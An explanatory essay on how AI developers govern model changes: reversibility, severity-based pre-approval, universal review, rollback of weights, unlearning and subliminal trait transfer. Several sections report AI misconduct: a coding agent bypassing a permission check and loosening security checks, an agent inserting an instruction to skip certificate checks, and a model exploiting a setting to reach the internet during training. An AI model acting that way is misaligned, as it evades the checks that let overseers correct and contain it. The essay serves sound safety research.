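A change can do grave harm even if the developer can undo it within an hour. Suppose the maker of the intensive-care software sends a retrained model to 4,000 beds at once, and that in any hour about one patient in a thousand becomes unstable. The old model detected 95% of these episodes, but the new one has a fault and detects only 45%. During the hour, about four patients become unstable, and the faulty model misses about two more of them than the old one would have. Even if the maker then restores the old model perfectly, patients may already have died because of the missed alarms.

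A change can be permanent but trivial. If a chatbot's developer deletes the field in the model's memory that records whether each user prefers a 12-hour or a 24-hour clock, and keeps no backup, at worst some users have to state their preference again.

A rule based only on reversibility would give the retrained monitor standing approval and send the clock setting to a reviewer. A rule based on scope and severity would require the monitor's new model to pass the agreed tests before the manufacturer released it, because the alarm is critical to patients in thousands of beds. It would give the clock setting standing approval, because that change could never do enough harm to justify a review.

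Defenders of reversibility can answer both cases with the break-even loss, but using it already requires an estimate of severity. The remaining disagreement is mainly about how to reduce the expected loss, which is the chance that a fault gets through multiplied by the loss it causes. Advance testing reduces that chance, while rollback limits the loss from faults that get through.

Suppose 5% of changes in some class are faulty and each fault causes a loss of 100, so the expected loss is 5 per change. Tests that catch 80% of the faults reduce it to 1. Rollback that limits the loss from each fault to 20 has the same effect, and using both reduces the expected loss to 0.2. For the monitor, rollback comes too late to prevent most of the loss, so the manufacturer has to rely on tests. For a chatbot whose tone is hard to test well but whose old version is easy to restore, the developer has to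 rely on rollback. A developer should therefore favour declared scope where it has good tests and reversibility where it has good means of recovery, and want both for any serious change.

### Irremediable harm in OpenAI's framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses a criterion close to irreversibility to decide which AI capabilities to track closely, rather than which model changes to pre-authorize. The framework deals with severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI closely tracks three areas of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To qualify for tracking, a capability must create a risk that is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (people could not already cause the same harm with existing tools) and "instantaneous or irremediable". The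 last criterion covers harm that people feel as soon as it occurs, and harm that becomes inevitable because there is no feasible remedy.

The "or" in this criterion means that the risk of a cyberattack shutting down a national power grid could qualify because the harm would be immediate, even if engineers could restore supply within days. OpenAI thus avoids the mistake in the intensive-care example of overlooking the harm done before a quick recovery.

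The criterion applies to outcomes in the world, unlike the reversibility rule, which applies to changes in the model. A risk may therefore be irremediable even though every model change that contributes to it is reversible. For example, a developer can undo a prompt edit in seconds, but if the edit led a model to help someone release a dangerous pathogen, undoing it wouldn't contain the outbreak.

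Once OpenAI has decided to track a risk, it doesn't use irremediability to decide which model changes need a fresh evaluation. That depends mainly on whether a new or updated deployment could plausibly reach a capability threshold that existing safeguards don't address. OpenAI gives four examples of deployments that the framework covers:

- every frontier model it plans to release externally
- an AI agent that substantially advances the capability frontier, even if only OpenAI's own staff will use it
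- a significant change in how it deploys an existing model, if its earlier reports on the model no longer reasonably apply
- an incremental update or distilled model with an unexpectedly large gain in capability (distillation trains one model on another's outputs)

The first item covers a hosted release that OpenAI could withdraw the same day. The third groups publishing a model's weights with letting customers fine-tune it and adding significant new features, although only publication can't be reversed. Permanence does affect testing indirectly, since OpenAI suggests that if it plans to publish the weights, evaluators should fine-tune the model to approximate what misusers could get out of it.

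The framework also contains something close to pre-authorization. If OpenAI has found that a model doesn't reach its "High" capability threshold, then models that it fine-tunes, distils or compresses from it will ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to expect a significant gain in capability. The original model's classification carries over to the new one. Like the FDA's approach, this relies on a judgement made before the change, but OpenAI doesn't require a list of permitted changes or a test agreed with an outside body.

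The framework is the second version and dates from April 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. It sets a much lower bar for serious harm, including risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, and its definition has no condition about remedies. OpenAI (2026) said in its announcement that the older framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, and the company was applying that older framework to a new model in August.

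### Forecasts for models with no fixed use

The scope-and-severity rule depends on someone predicting what a change will do and how bad a failure would be, usually before the new model exists. The FDA, for example, believes it would have difficulty assessing in advance most changes to a device's indications for use (the condition and patients the device is for), and it generally keeps such changes out of the plans.

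This restriction leaves plenty of useful changes for an intensive-care monitor, but a general-purpose model has no comparable list of uses. The same chatbot might draft contracts and search a company's code for security holes, and a fine-tune meant to improve the first task could affect the second. A developer that wrote "improve performance on legal documents" in a plan would describe its aim accurately without limiting what else might change.

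Tests agreed beforehand help only with the abilities they cover. In the FDA's example, the manufacturer happened to notice that its model could predict instability. That device had one task, whereas a general-purpose model can gain abilities in areas nobody thought to examine. OpenAI requires review for an unexpected gain in capability, and the nuclear rule requires it for a new type of accident, but somebody has to detect the novelty first.

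Developers' own documents give reasons to distrust forecasts of severity. OpenAI regards any one-time test of a frontier model's capabilities as a lower bound, because users keep finding better ways to elicit its abilities after release. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company describes its approach to harmful manipulation, such as influence operations, as exploratory and says monitoring after release may work better than evaluation before it. Until a developer can estimate how severe a risk is, it can't use severity to pre-authorize changes.

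Developers may not learn how severe a change is until they have built the model. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its framework, in a forthcoming model called Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of internal evaluations and expert assessments. OpenAI made this judgment about severity by testing a model it had already built. The announcement doesn't reveal what OpenAI had predicted earlier, so it isn't evidence that a forecast failed.

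In these forecasts, underestimating severity is also more harmful than overestimating it. An overestimate wastes a review, but if a developer underestimates a true loss of 80 by a factor of ten, the change appears to risk a loss of only 8 and goes ahead without review. Advocates of reversibility would say that their rule requires an easier prediction. To prepare for a rollback, the developer doesn't need to know which fault will appear, so long as it can notice the fault and restore the old version before much harm is done. But as the monitor example shows, some faults do most of their harm before anyone notices them.

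For some deployments, defenders of declared scope have a better answer, which is to limit the system around the model. A developer can list the tools the model may use, the accounts it can reach and the customers who have access, even though it can't list everything people might ask a general-purpose model. Suppose the fine-tuned customer-support model in the earlier example can issue refunds of up to $50, and the surrounding software caps total refunds at $10,000 a day. As long as the software enforces the cap, direct losses from mistaken refunds can't exceed that amount, so the developer can declare the limit without predicting how the new weights will behave.

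The method is much less useful for a model that answers questions from the public, because the main danger may lie in what people do with the answers. Restricting the model's tools or stating a narrow purpose doesn't limit that harm. A developer could still give standing approval to changes that leave the model's abilities and safeguards nearly untouched, but it would need evidence from the new model to know which changes qualify.

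## The case for reviewing every consequential change

A developer that needs evidence from the new model anyway could require it for every consequential change. Under this third rule, no such change takes effect on standing approval. Someone tests the changed system, and someone other than the proposer decides whether to adopt it. The developer still saves the old version and prepares to restore it so that it can recover from a bad change, but never treats the ability to roll back as a reason to approve one.

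### Faults that nobody notices

The main argument for reviewing every consequential change is that rollback depends on someone noticing a fault, tracing it to a particular change and deciding to reverse it. If a fine-tune makes a support chatbot rude, customers will probably complain. But a change to an evaluator, a monitor or the approval procedure affects the developer's ability to notice faults. Even if the developer could reverse such a change in seconds by restoring a few settings, they may never do so, because the change has weakened the checks that would have revealed the fault.

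Suppose a faulty model causes a loss of 2 an hour, as in an earlier example, and a monitor has a 10% chance of detecting the fault each hour. The fault then lasts ten hours on average and causes a loss of 20, well below the break-even loss of 50. Now an agent adjusts the monitor to produce fewer false alarms, and the chance of detection falls to 1% an hour. The next fault will last 100 hours on average and cause a loss of 200. The adjustment's only visible effect is a welcome drop in alarms. It does harm only through other changes, which the developer pre-authorized on the assumption that the monitor would catch their faults.

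*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, a survey by Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), describes a coding agent that finds a way around a permission check. If the agent saves the trick as a reusable skill, later tasks become unsafe. If it revises the procedure for admitting new skills to skip security checks, many later updates may become unsafe too. An evaluator that rewards only finished tasks would approve both changes.

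*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) summarizes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno that produced a fault of this kind. One agent in the system rewrote another's instructions. The benchmark included tasks with self-signed security certificates, which no outside authority has vouched for, and these led the first agent to add a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on a clean benchmark. A developer that had saved an early version could easily have restored it, but would have seen no reason to if it tested only whether the code ran.

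Defenders of reversibility can accept all this and exclude monitors and evaluators from standing approval, as Ghanem does. Users also notice some faults that tests miss, as they did with an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o. But a change can weaken detection without altering the monitor. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company's monitoring depends partly on models writing out their reasoning, and that a model that states its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that omits it. An ordinary fine-tune could therefore make a monitor less effective by changing what the model writes. A developer would have to test for this before claiming that the fine-tune left detection intact.

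### Whether rollback makes developers test less

A developer that can restore the old version within minutes has less reason to spend a week testing the new one. Testing less is often sensible, because a review isn't worth the time when rollback leaves little harm. But developers may overestimate how well rollback works and skip tests they still need.

A developer may well make this mistake because its rollback records include only the faults it noticed. Suppose 100 faulty changes enter service, and the developer notices 50 and reverses 48 of them. Its records show a success rate of 96%, although it has recovered from only 48% of the faults. In the earlier example, skipping review made sense only if rollback succeeded more than about 56% of the time, so a developer relying on those records would skip reviews that were worth doing.

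There seems to be no study of whether developers with good rollback test less, so this argument is weaker than the one from detection. Developers can also resist the temptation to test less by making it a policy to test every new version of their model, as Vallabhaneni and colleagues do.

### Separating proposals from approval

Gong and colleagues recommend that developers keep a candidate update apart from the live system until they have assessed it. The candidate can run in an isolated copy, or beside the live system without its outputs taking effect. Whoever proposes an update should not have the power to approve it, and good test results are evidence for the decision but don't authorize the update by themselves. Using a different model as the checker may not be enough, because two models can miss the same problems. If an update changes evaluators or update procedures, it must not be able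 to modify or replace the authority that approves it.

*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) describes a system along these lines. Its agent may propose changes to its own policy, but only in a restricted format that covers rules such as thresholds and blocked categories. The format cannot express edits to the tests used to judge the proposal. Software then determines whether the change tightens or loosens the policy. A tightening change that passes its tests may take effect automatically, while a loosening change always needs a human decision. The system also rejects any proposal whose measured effects differ from the agent's prediction.

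Soni applies stricter conditions when the system tries to improve its abilities. The improvement must be strict and verified, the tests must include fresh material, and the score must depend on correct answers instead of the model's stated confidence. The system must not be able to edit these criteria, and operators must be able to reverse the change in one step. Reversibility is therefore required, but it can't make up for a failed test. In one trial, a small model's accuracy rose from 20% to 70%, and the system rejected one candidate that only inflated its confidence and another that lowered accuracy.

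Soni also tests the checkers. He gives each one a deliberately broken version of the system, such as one in which an action can bypass approval, and requires the checker to find the fault. This directly addresses the problem of a monitor that has stopped working without anyone noticing.

Soni tested his own system, a limitation he acknowledges. Automatic tightening could also make oversight worse, a risk his rule doesn't address. In his demonstration, the system lowered its notification threshold from 0.80 to 0.59, which would presumably produce more notifications. Recipients who are already overloaded may begin to ignore them.

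### A statistical test for each change

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) specifies how much evidence a change should need. The developer freezes the candidate before drawing the test cases. If anyone uses the results to adjust the candidate, the adjusted version needs new cases. The developer must also declare in advance the goals it hopes to improve, the abilities it wants to protect and the margins for each.

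Lonkar assumes that an automated evaluator does most of the scoring and that it may favour the candidate. A second set of cases therefore compares the evaluator with a more trusted procedure, such as a program that verifies answers or a panel of human judges. For each goal or ability, the developer calculates a cautious estimate of the true gain:

L = measured gain − √(2 ln(1/e) / n) − [measured bias + √(8 ln(1/c) / m)]

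Here n is the number of test cases and m is the number used to measure the evaluator's bias. The square roots are allowances for chance, and e and c are the accepted probabilities that these allowances are too small. Scores run from 0 to 1. The candidate passes if L reaches a minimum improvement δ on at least one goal and is no lower than −ε on every protected ability. ε is the largest loss the developer will tolerate. The candidate must also meet every mandatory requirement, such as limits on its tools, and then complete a small trial in service.

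For example, suppose n and m are 5,000, e and c are 0.005, and δ is 0.05. A measured gain of 0.30 with a measured bias of 0.05 gives L = 0.30 − 0.046 − 0.05 − 0.092, or about 0.11, so the candidate meets that goal. If the measured bias were 0.15, L would be about 0.01 and the candidate would fail, although the best estimate of its gain would still be 0.15.

An agent that proposes enough candidates will eventually get a bad one through an ordinary test by luck. Lonkar therefore divides a fixed total probability of error, such as 5%, among all the candidates the agent will ever propose. The tenth candidate's share is a hundredth of the first's. He also compares each candidate's protected abilities with those of a fixed earlier version, which prevents small losses from accumulating, as the FDA feared they would.

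He tested the rule in a simulation of 3,000 campaigns with ten candidates each. Each candidate was equally likely to be good (a true gain of 0.25) or harmful (a true loss of 0.10). The naive alternative made the same allowance for chance in the test cases but ignored the evaluator's bias. It accepted every good candidate in all the conditions below.

| Cases in each sample | Evaluator bias | Campaigns with a harmful acceptance, naive rule | Campaigns with a harmful acceptance, Lonkar's rule | Good candidates accepted, Lonkar's rule |
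|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 52.6% |
| 5,000 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 76.2% |
| 5,000 | 0.25 | 2,997 | 0 | 65.7% |
| 20,000 | 0.25 | 2,997 | 0 | 100% |

With a bias of 0.25, a harmful candidate appears to bring a gain of 0.15, above the required 0.05. The naive rule therefore failed in 2,997 of the 3,000 campaigns. By chance, about three campaigns in 3,000 would contain no harmful candidate, so the rule probably failed in almost every campaign where it could. Larger samples didn't help, because they reduce random error but not bias.

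Lonkar's rule accepted no harmful candidates in these conditions, but with 5,000 cases and a bias of 0.25 it rejected about a third of the good ones. When the evaluator had no bias, it rejected nearly half of them and prevented no mistakes, because the naive rule made none. With 20,000 cases it accepted all the good candidates, although Lonkar notes that he had set good and harmful candidates far apart.

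The rule also depends on measuring the bias with representative cases. In a further test, the real bias was 0.25 but the estimate from the calibration cases was 0.05, and the rule accepted a harmful candidate in all 3,000 campaigns, even with samples of 100,000. Lonkar tested the rule only in simulation, with no real agent, so his result is statistical and doesn't establish that the rule would work for a developer. He also warns that rare catastrophes need a separate limit because an average score can hide them.

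### Safety cases for training runs

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases, the structured arguments mentioned earlier, before frontier reinforcement-learning runs could continue. The requirement would apply even though a training run looks like an ideal candidate for standing approval, since it leaves the old weights unchanged and can be stopped at any time.

Recent events suggest that this view is too optimistic for the most capable models. On 20 September, one of OpenAI's models exploited a faulty setting and gained access to the internet, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026). OpenAI suspended training for the rest of the month while it developed and tested new safety methods. It could keep the old weights throughout, but they offered no protection against what a model in training might do outside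 its training environment.

OpenAI had already held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run in August. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company was using smaller runs to assess the model's behaviour, validate its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. OpenAI also expected its teams to pause training or evaluation with tools if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false, which reverses the usual burden of proof.

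By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and was asking for stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It also required a safety review before a model could move from isolated research to use by employees, and another before public release. The company acknowledged that these requirements slow its releases.

Safety engineers would probably welcome the attention to training. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticize most existing work on safety cases for advanced AI for concentrating on the decision to deploy. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and that testing the finished engine is only one part of the argument. They also warn of "paper safety", in which the safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the organization already wanted to do.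 OpenAI runs its own reviews, with oversight from a committee of its foundation's board, so outsiders can't easily tell how often a safety case changes a decision.

### More changes than people can read

A developer can write a safety case for each of a few very large training runs, but not for each of thousands of prompt edits and fine-tunes. Software companies' experience suggests what happens when the number of changes grows faster than the number of reviewers.

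He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had told them to double their output with AI. The average number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Total volume grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled.

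The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share of changes on which a human reviewer wrote a comment also fell, from about 39% to 21%. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment.

This evidence comes from one company, which was reviewing code rather than new models. But a similar pattern appears closer to AI development. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organizations, including 179 prominent AI developers. Humans still reviewed about 80% of changes with no sign of AI authorship, but less than 30% of changes from contributors classed as fleet operators, presumably people who run many agents at once. Interviews with 24 developers in *Level Up!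 AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) point to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews.

The value of universal review depends on how quickly its quality falls as reviewers spend less time on each change. Suppose reviewers have 100 hours, a full review takes two hours and catches 80% of faults, and 100 changes arrive, of which five are faulty. If the reviewers fully review a random half of the changes, they catch two faults on average. If they instead spend one hour on every change and catch 60% of faults, they catch three. But if a one-hour review catches only 30%, they catch 1.5, fewer than if they had left half of the changes unread. He and colleagues' figures don't show which case is more realistic, because a reviewer who approves without comment may have read the change carefully.

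A hurried approval can also be worse than none, because it leaves a record that someone reviewed the change, and people who rely on that record may relax their own checks. AI leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research work, so a rule that requires a person to sign every consequential change could easily produce many hurried approvals.

### What people still have to decide

Supporters of the rule reply that people don't have to read every change for each one to need fresh evidence. Software can run the tests, reject most bad candidates and leave people with a few hard decisions. Lonkar, for example, doesn't require human approval for each low-impact update. Supporters therefore concede that many changes will take effect without case-by-case review in the strict sense, but these changes will be allowed because they passed new tests rather than because someone could undo them.

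A study by He and colleagues gives this reply some support. As automated review replaced human review, the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and AI-written changes were no more likely to precede a bug fix than a new feature. The researchers treat this only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, because their measures miss incidents and long-term maintenance problems. Someone also has to notice a fault before a change is reversed, so less careful review could itself keep the number of reversals low.

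The reply is strongest where a program can verify the answer, as with code or mathematics. Elsewhere, Lonkar's rule could take more human time than it saves. In one of his planning examples, the first candidate needs 67,651 calibration cases for each goal or protected ability. If people had to judge those cases at one minute each, they would need more than 1,100 hours for one goal or ability. Lonkar's calculation is deliberately conservative, and better statistical methods might reduce the number considerably. But tone, honesty and manipulation often need human judgement, and a fine-tune can change them unintentionally.

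People would still choose the goals, which abilities to protect and what losses to tolerate before testing begins. They would also decide on changes with a high impact or unclear consequences, such as granting access to sensitive data. They would have to approve any change to the evaluators, the monitors or the approval procedure, since automated evidence about such a change may come from the system it alters.

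A reviewer can make that last kind of decision without reading the whole system. Gong and colleagues suggest scoring the same saved versions of the model with the old and new evaluators, which separates a change in the evaluator from a change in the model. For a monitor, the developer could run both versions on 10,000 saved conversations and show the reviewer only those where the two disagree. The developer could also add some deliberately faulty cases, as Soni does, although these cover only failures someone has already imagined. For other failures, the developer could keep the old monitor running beside the new one for several weeks, so that faults only the old one detects still raise an alarm.

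## Whether restoring old weights undoes a training change

A developer that has saved a model's weights can restore them exactly, which completely undoes a training change as far as the weights are concerned. To confirm the match, it can compute a checksum, a short code derived from the whole file, when it saves the weights and again when it reloads them. The restored model may still word the same answer differently from one day to the next, as it did before the change, because chatbot output is usually partly random.

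Storing old weights is also cheap. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes (TB). To resume training from the same point, the developer also needs the state of the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights. Adam, a common optimizer, typically keeps a more precise copy of each weight and two running averages that guide the next adjustment. At four bytes each, these add 12 TB, bringing the full checkpoint to 14 TB. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, storing the weights costs $480 a year and storing the full checkpoint costs $3,360. If a long training run saved 200 full checkpoints, they would fill 2,800 TB and cost $672,000 a year, so developers have a reason to delete most of them.

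### Removing an adapter

Some training changes are even easier to reverse because they never touch the original weights. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the most common method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA. The developer freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and trains a small addition to it, called an adapter:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

B and A are thin matrices, r is their shared inner dimension (the rank), and α sets the strength of the addition. If W₀ has 8,192 rows and columns, it contains about 67 million numbers. At rank 16, B and A together contain about 262,000, or 0.4% as many. The developer can undo the change by no longer adding BA, because W₀ itself is unchanged.

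A full fine-tune overwrites the original weights. Each training step depends on the current weights and the examples in that batch, and the developer normally keeps no record of the individual adjustments. Without a checkpoint, the developer therefore has no recorded change to subtract from the new weights. It could have saved the total difference between the old and new weights, but that file would be about as large as the checkpoint.

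Adapters lose some of this advantage when developers merge them into the base model, which they often do so that the model runs faster. Subtracting BA afterwards may not give back exactly W₀, because computers round the results. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, adding 0.07 to 9.96 gives 10.03, which the machine stores as 10.0, and subtracting 0.07 then gives 9.93 instead of 9.96. The errors are small and may not affect behaviour, but a developer that wants an exact return should keep the unmerged base. It should also record the order of its changes, because if it trained a second adapter on top of the first, removing the first leaves the second attached to a model it was never trained for.

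### The system around the weights

Restoring the correct weights may not bring back the old behaviour. Suppose that in June the developer of the customer-support chatbot restores weights it saved in January. Since January, its engineers have converted the chatbot's memory from free text to structured records, which the old model never learned to read. The refund tool now requires a currency code, which the old model leaves out. The team has also rewritten the prompt to suit the newer model and retrained the safeguard classifier on the newer model's phrasing, so the classifier may miss some of what the old model writes.

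The remedy is to save a checkpoint in a versioned bundle with the prompts, safeguards, memory format, tools and settings it needs to behave as before. Lonkar would also include feature flags (switches that turn functions on and off), the rules that route requests to different models, and the steps for converting stored data back.

Robots depend on their surroundings in the same way, and the dependence is easier to see. In *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) note that a learned correction to a robot's grasp can stop working once someone replaces the gripper. They also list a comparison in which updating the normalization, the scaling applied to a model's numbers, could break what the robot had retained. They say snapshots of purely digital systems can often be restored. The word "often" seems right, since restoring a snapshot only works if everything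 it connects to still fits.

Restoring the whole bundle also has drawbacks. For memory, Lonkar mentions two methods, restoring a snapshot or reversing the conversion. *ChronoMem* (2026), a version-control system for the memory of AI agents, uses snapshots. After a rollback, the agent reads its memory as if nothing later had been written. If a customer reported a new address in May, the chatbot loses it. Reversing the conversion would keep the address, but also anything the faulty model wrote.

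In *MMLA*, Zou and Donz (2026) propose separate rollback procedures for the parameters that adapt during use and the stored memory, so an operator could return the parameters to an earlier state without changing the memory. A compatibility manifest records which versions can work together. Zou and Donz have tested some components but not the complete design, so its benefit remains unproven.

Safeguards make the problem harder. Putting January's safeguards back would reopen every loophole that engineers have closed since, so a sensible developer would probably restore the old weights and keep the current safeguards. Automatic rollback seemed uncontroversial earlier because it covered only returns to a version that had already been in service. Nobody has run January's weights with June's safeguards, so that combination needs at least a short test before it reaches customers.

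### Training a fault away

A developer that no longer has the old weights, or that wants to keep later improvements, may try to fix forward by training the model further to remove the fault. Researchers call this unlearning when the aim is to remove specific knowledge or abilities. Unlearning can leave the unwanted knowledge in place.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested whether unlearning erases information or only makes it harder to access. They applied unlearning methods to a set of facts, fine-tuned the model on some of those facts, and tested it on the rest. They chose facts that could not be inferred from one another, so retraining on some would help with the others only if the information was still in the weights. For facts learned in pretraining, the model recovered 88% of its original accuracy, which shows that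 most of the information had remained.

Knowledge the researchers had added by fine-tuning appeared easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining. This is encouraging for developers trying to reverse a recent fine-tune, though they are also the developers most likely to have a checkpoint they could restore instead.

Newer methods work better but need much more computing power. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, added random noise to the weights of a model that had undergone unlearning, then trained this noisy copy to reproduce the outputs of the model without the noise. On small language and arithmetic tasks, the strongest version resisted relearning as well as a model retrained from scratch without the unwanted material. It needed 60–80% of the computing power that retraining would have taken, while reloading a checkpoint takes almost none.

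The experiment by Lee and colleagues works because a badly damaged or newly initialized student learns the behaviour it is trained on without acquiring the hidden ability. But a student that starts from the same weights as its teacher can pick up traits that are never mentioned in its training data.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Before a developer withdraws a changed model, some of its outputs may be used to train other models. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can pass on its traits this way even through data that seems unrelated to them, an effect they named subliminal learning. *Nature* published the work in 2026.

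Researchers gave a teacher model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it generate lists of numbers. They removed any reference to the trait from the lists and fine-tuned a student model on the rest. According to Swissinfo's *Los modelos de IA pasan «subliminalmente» rasgos no deseados*, the student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite. Harmful traits were also passed on. Students trained on numbers from a misaligned teacher, one with harmful tendencies, sometimes encouraged crime and violence, even after the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations, such as 666.

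The effect appeared mainly when teacher and student came from the same base model, and a simplified version of Cloud and colleagues' mathematical argument explains why. Let the base model have weights θ₀ and the teacher θ₀ + Δ, where Δ is the change that gave it the trait. For small changes, the teacher's outputs on the training inputs differ from the base model's by about JΔ, where J records how sensitive each output is to each weight. The student starts at θ₀ and takes one small step, of size η, to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. That step is

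s = ηJᵀJΔ

To see whether the student has moved in the teacher's direction, multiply the two changes together:

Δ · s = η|JΔ|² ≥ 0

The result can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the training inputs are about. The argument doesn't give the size of the effect on any particular trait. If the student starts from different weights, its J is also different, and the guarantee no longer holds.

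van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the animal experiment on smaller public models. Each teacher produced 30,000 number sequences, and the researchers kept 10,000 that passed the filter. They confirmed the effect in Qwen, a Chinese model, and extended it to politicians. One Qwen student mentioned Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers, against 0.06% for the control. The effect was weaker in Google's Gemma and almost absent in Ministral, a French model. Some animals even became less popular with students trained on their numbers.

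The reproduction also suggests that inspecting the data won't reveal the trait. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish sequences written by a teacher model that favored pandas from ordinary ones. It scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A better classifier might do better, but an ordinary filter would have passed these sequences.

Real training data are mostly prose, and the evidence that traits pass through prose is weaker. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports that preferences for animals can pass through faithful paraphrases of unrelated text, but only two of the five traits tested showed strong transmission.

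A model can also become more capable by training on another model's answers. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a teacher to count letters in lists of words and then had it answer unrelated instructions. A student fine-tuned on those answers improved at letter counting from 27.3% to 59.8%, compared with the teacher's 95.2%. The student already had a weaker form of the ability, but a developer that withdrew a model for becoming too capable at something might still find part of the gain in a model trained on its answers.

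### Disputes about how far the effect extends

Researchers disagree about when subliminal learning occurs. Nief and colleagues consider it a by-product of LoRA. In their experiments, it was strongest at intermediate adapter ranks and disappeared under full fine-tuning. It also depended on the system prompt. At one rank, a student model trained on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt used in training and 12.9% without one, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model.

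Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) also found the effect under full fine-tuning, in a model with 160 million parameters (*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*). They also tested what teacher and student need to have in common, using Pythia, a family of small research models that differ in controlled ways. They counted the students that favoured the target animal more than any control did, and measured how much that preference increased among those students.

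| What teacher and student had in common | Students above every control | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of the training data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

So a shared base isn't strictly necessary, but it makes a large difference in Pythia. The gap was smaller in OLMo, another model family, where the median increase was 9.6 points for the same model and 2.5 points for models with different starting weights and training data. These models are tiny by current standards, and nobody knows how the figures would change at a trillion parameters.

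The trait can also outlast several rounds of training. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a copy of Qwen to prefer owls, had it generate numbers, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on them. That copy then generated numbers to train the next, and the process continued for ten generations in three separate chains. The initial owl-preferring models mentioned owls in every answer. The rate fell to 55.6% in the first generation and was still 21.1% in the tenth. Before fine-tuning, Qwen never mentioned owls in 300 answers.

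When Vo and colleagues removed the standing instructions, the tenth-generation models did not mention owls. But their measured internal activity was still shifted in the direction of the owl-loving models. When the researchers added that shift to the original model at the highest strength, again without the standing instructions, it mentioned owls in about 19% of answers on average across the three chains. A developer could therefore test a descendant, find nothing, and later see the trait return under a different prompt.

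Vo and colleagues chose two of their three chains because an unusually large share of the teacher's output had passed the filter, so the rates don't represent a typical teacher. They used one harmless trait and restarted from the same base every time. In another chain, the teacher wrote mostly text instead of numbers, little of it passed the filter, and the trait died out. The experiments show that a trait can be inherited over many generations, but not how often this would happen in a commercial training pipeline.

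### Tracing what came from the model

Subliminal learning matters more for rollback than its mixed results might suggest. Its dependence on a shared base model limits the effect elsewhere, but a withdrawn model and its successors commonly share a base because developers often build several models from one pretraining run. The trait may also be invisible in the data, so the developer can't rely on a search for suspicious examples and needs a record of which data came from which model.

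Suppose a developer withdraws a fine-tuned model after three weeks of internal use. By then, the model has written 400,000 training examples, graded answers in another model's reinforcement-learning run, and contributed code to the software that prepares training data. Restoring the old weights would not remove the examples or the code, or undo the effect of the grades on the other model.

The developer can delete the examples that nobody has used. If a successor has already trained on some of the others, the developer has to return it to a checkpoint from before that training. Suppose the successor first trained on them on day 20 of a 30-day run. With a full checkpoint from the end of day 19, the developer repeats 11 days of training, but if it kept only the final weights, it repeats all 30. Deleting intermediate checkpoints saves storage but increases the amount of training needed for a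 later recovery.

Grades are harder to remove because they leave no text, only adjustments to the successor's weights. The developer can have a trusted model regrade the same answers and see how many grades change. If very few do, the developer may reasonably leave the successor unchanged. This works only if the developer kept the answers and knows which version of the grader scored them. Luo and colleagues recommend that every score be linked to the evaluator, evidence and task definition that produced it.

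Even unchanged grades may not rule out the transfer of a preference. In some of Tang and colleagues' experiments, the student wrote all the text and the teacher only supplied its probabilities for each next word, yet the student still picked up the teacher's preference. A full set of probabilities contains far more information than a single grade, so ordinary grading is probably a weaker channel, but these results make it hard to dismiss.

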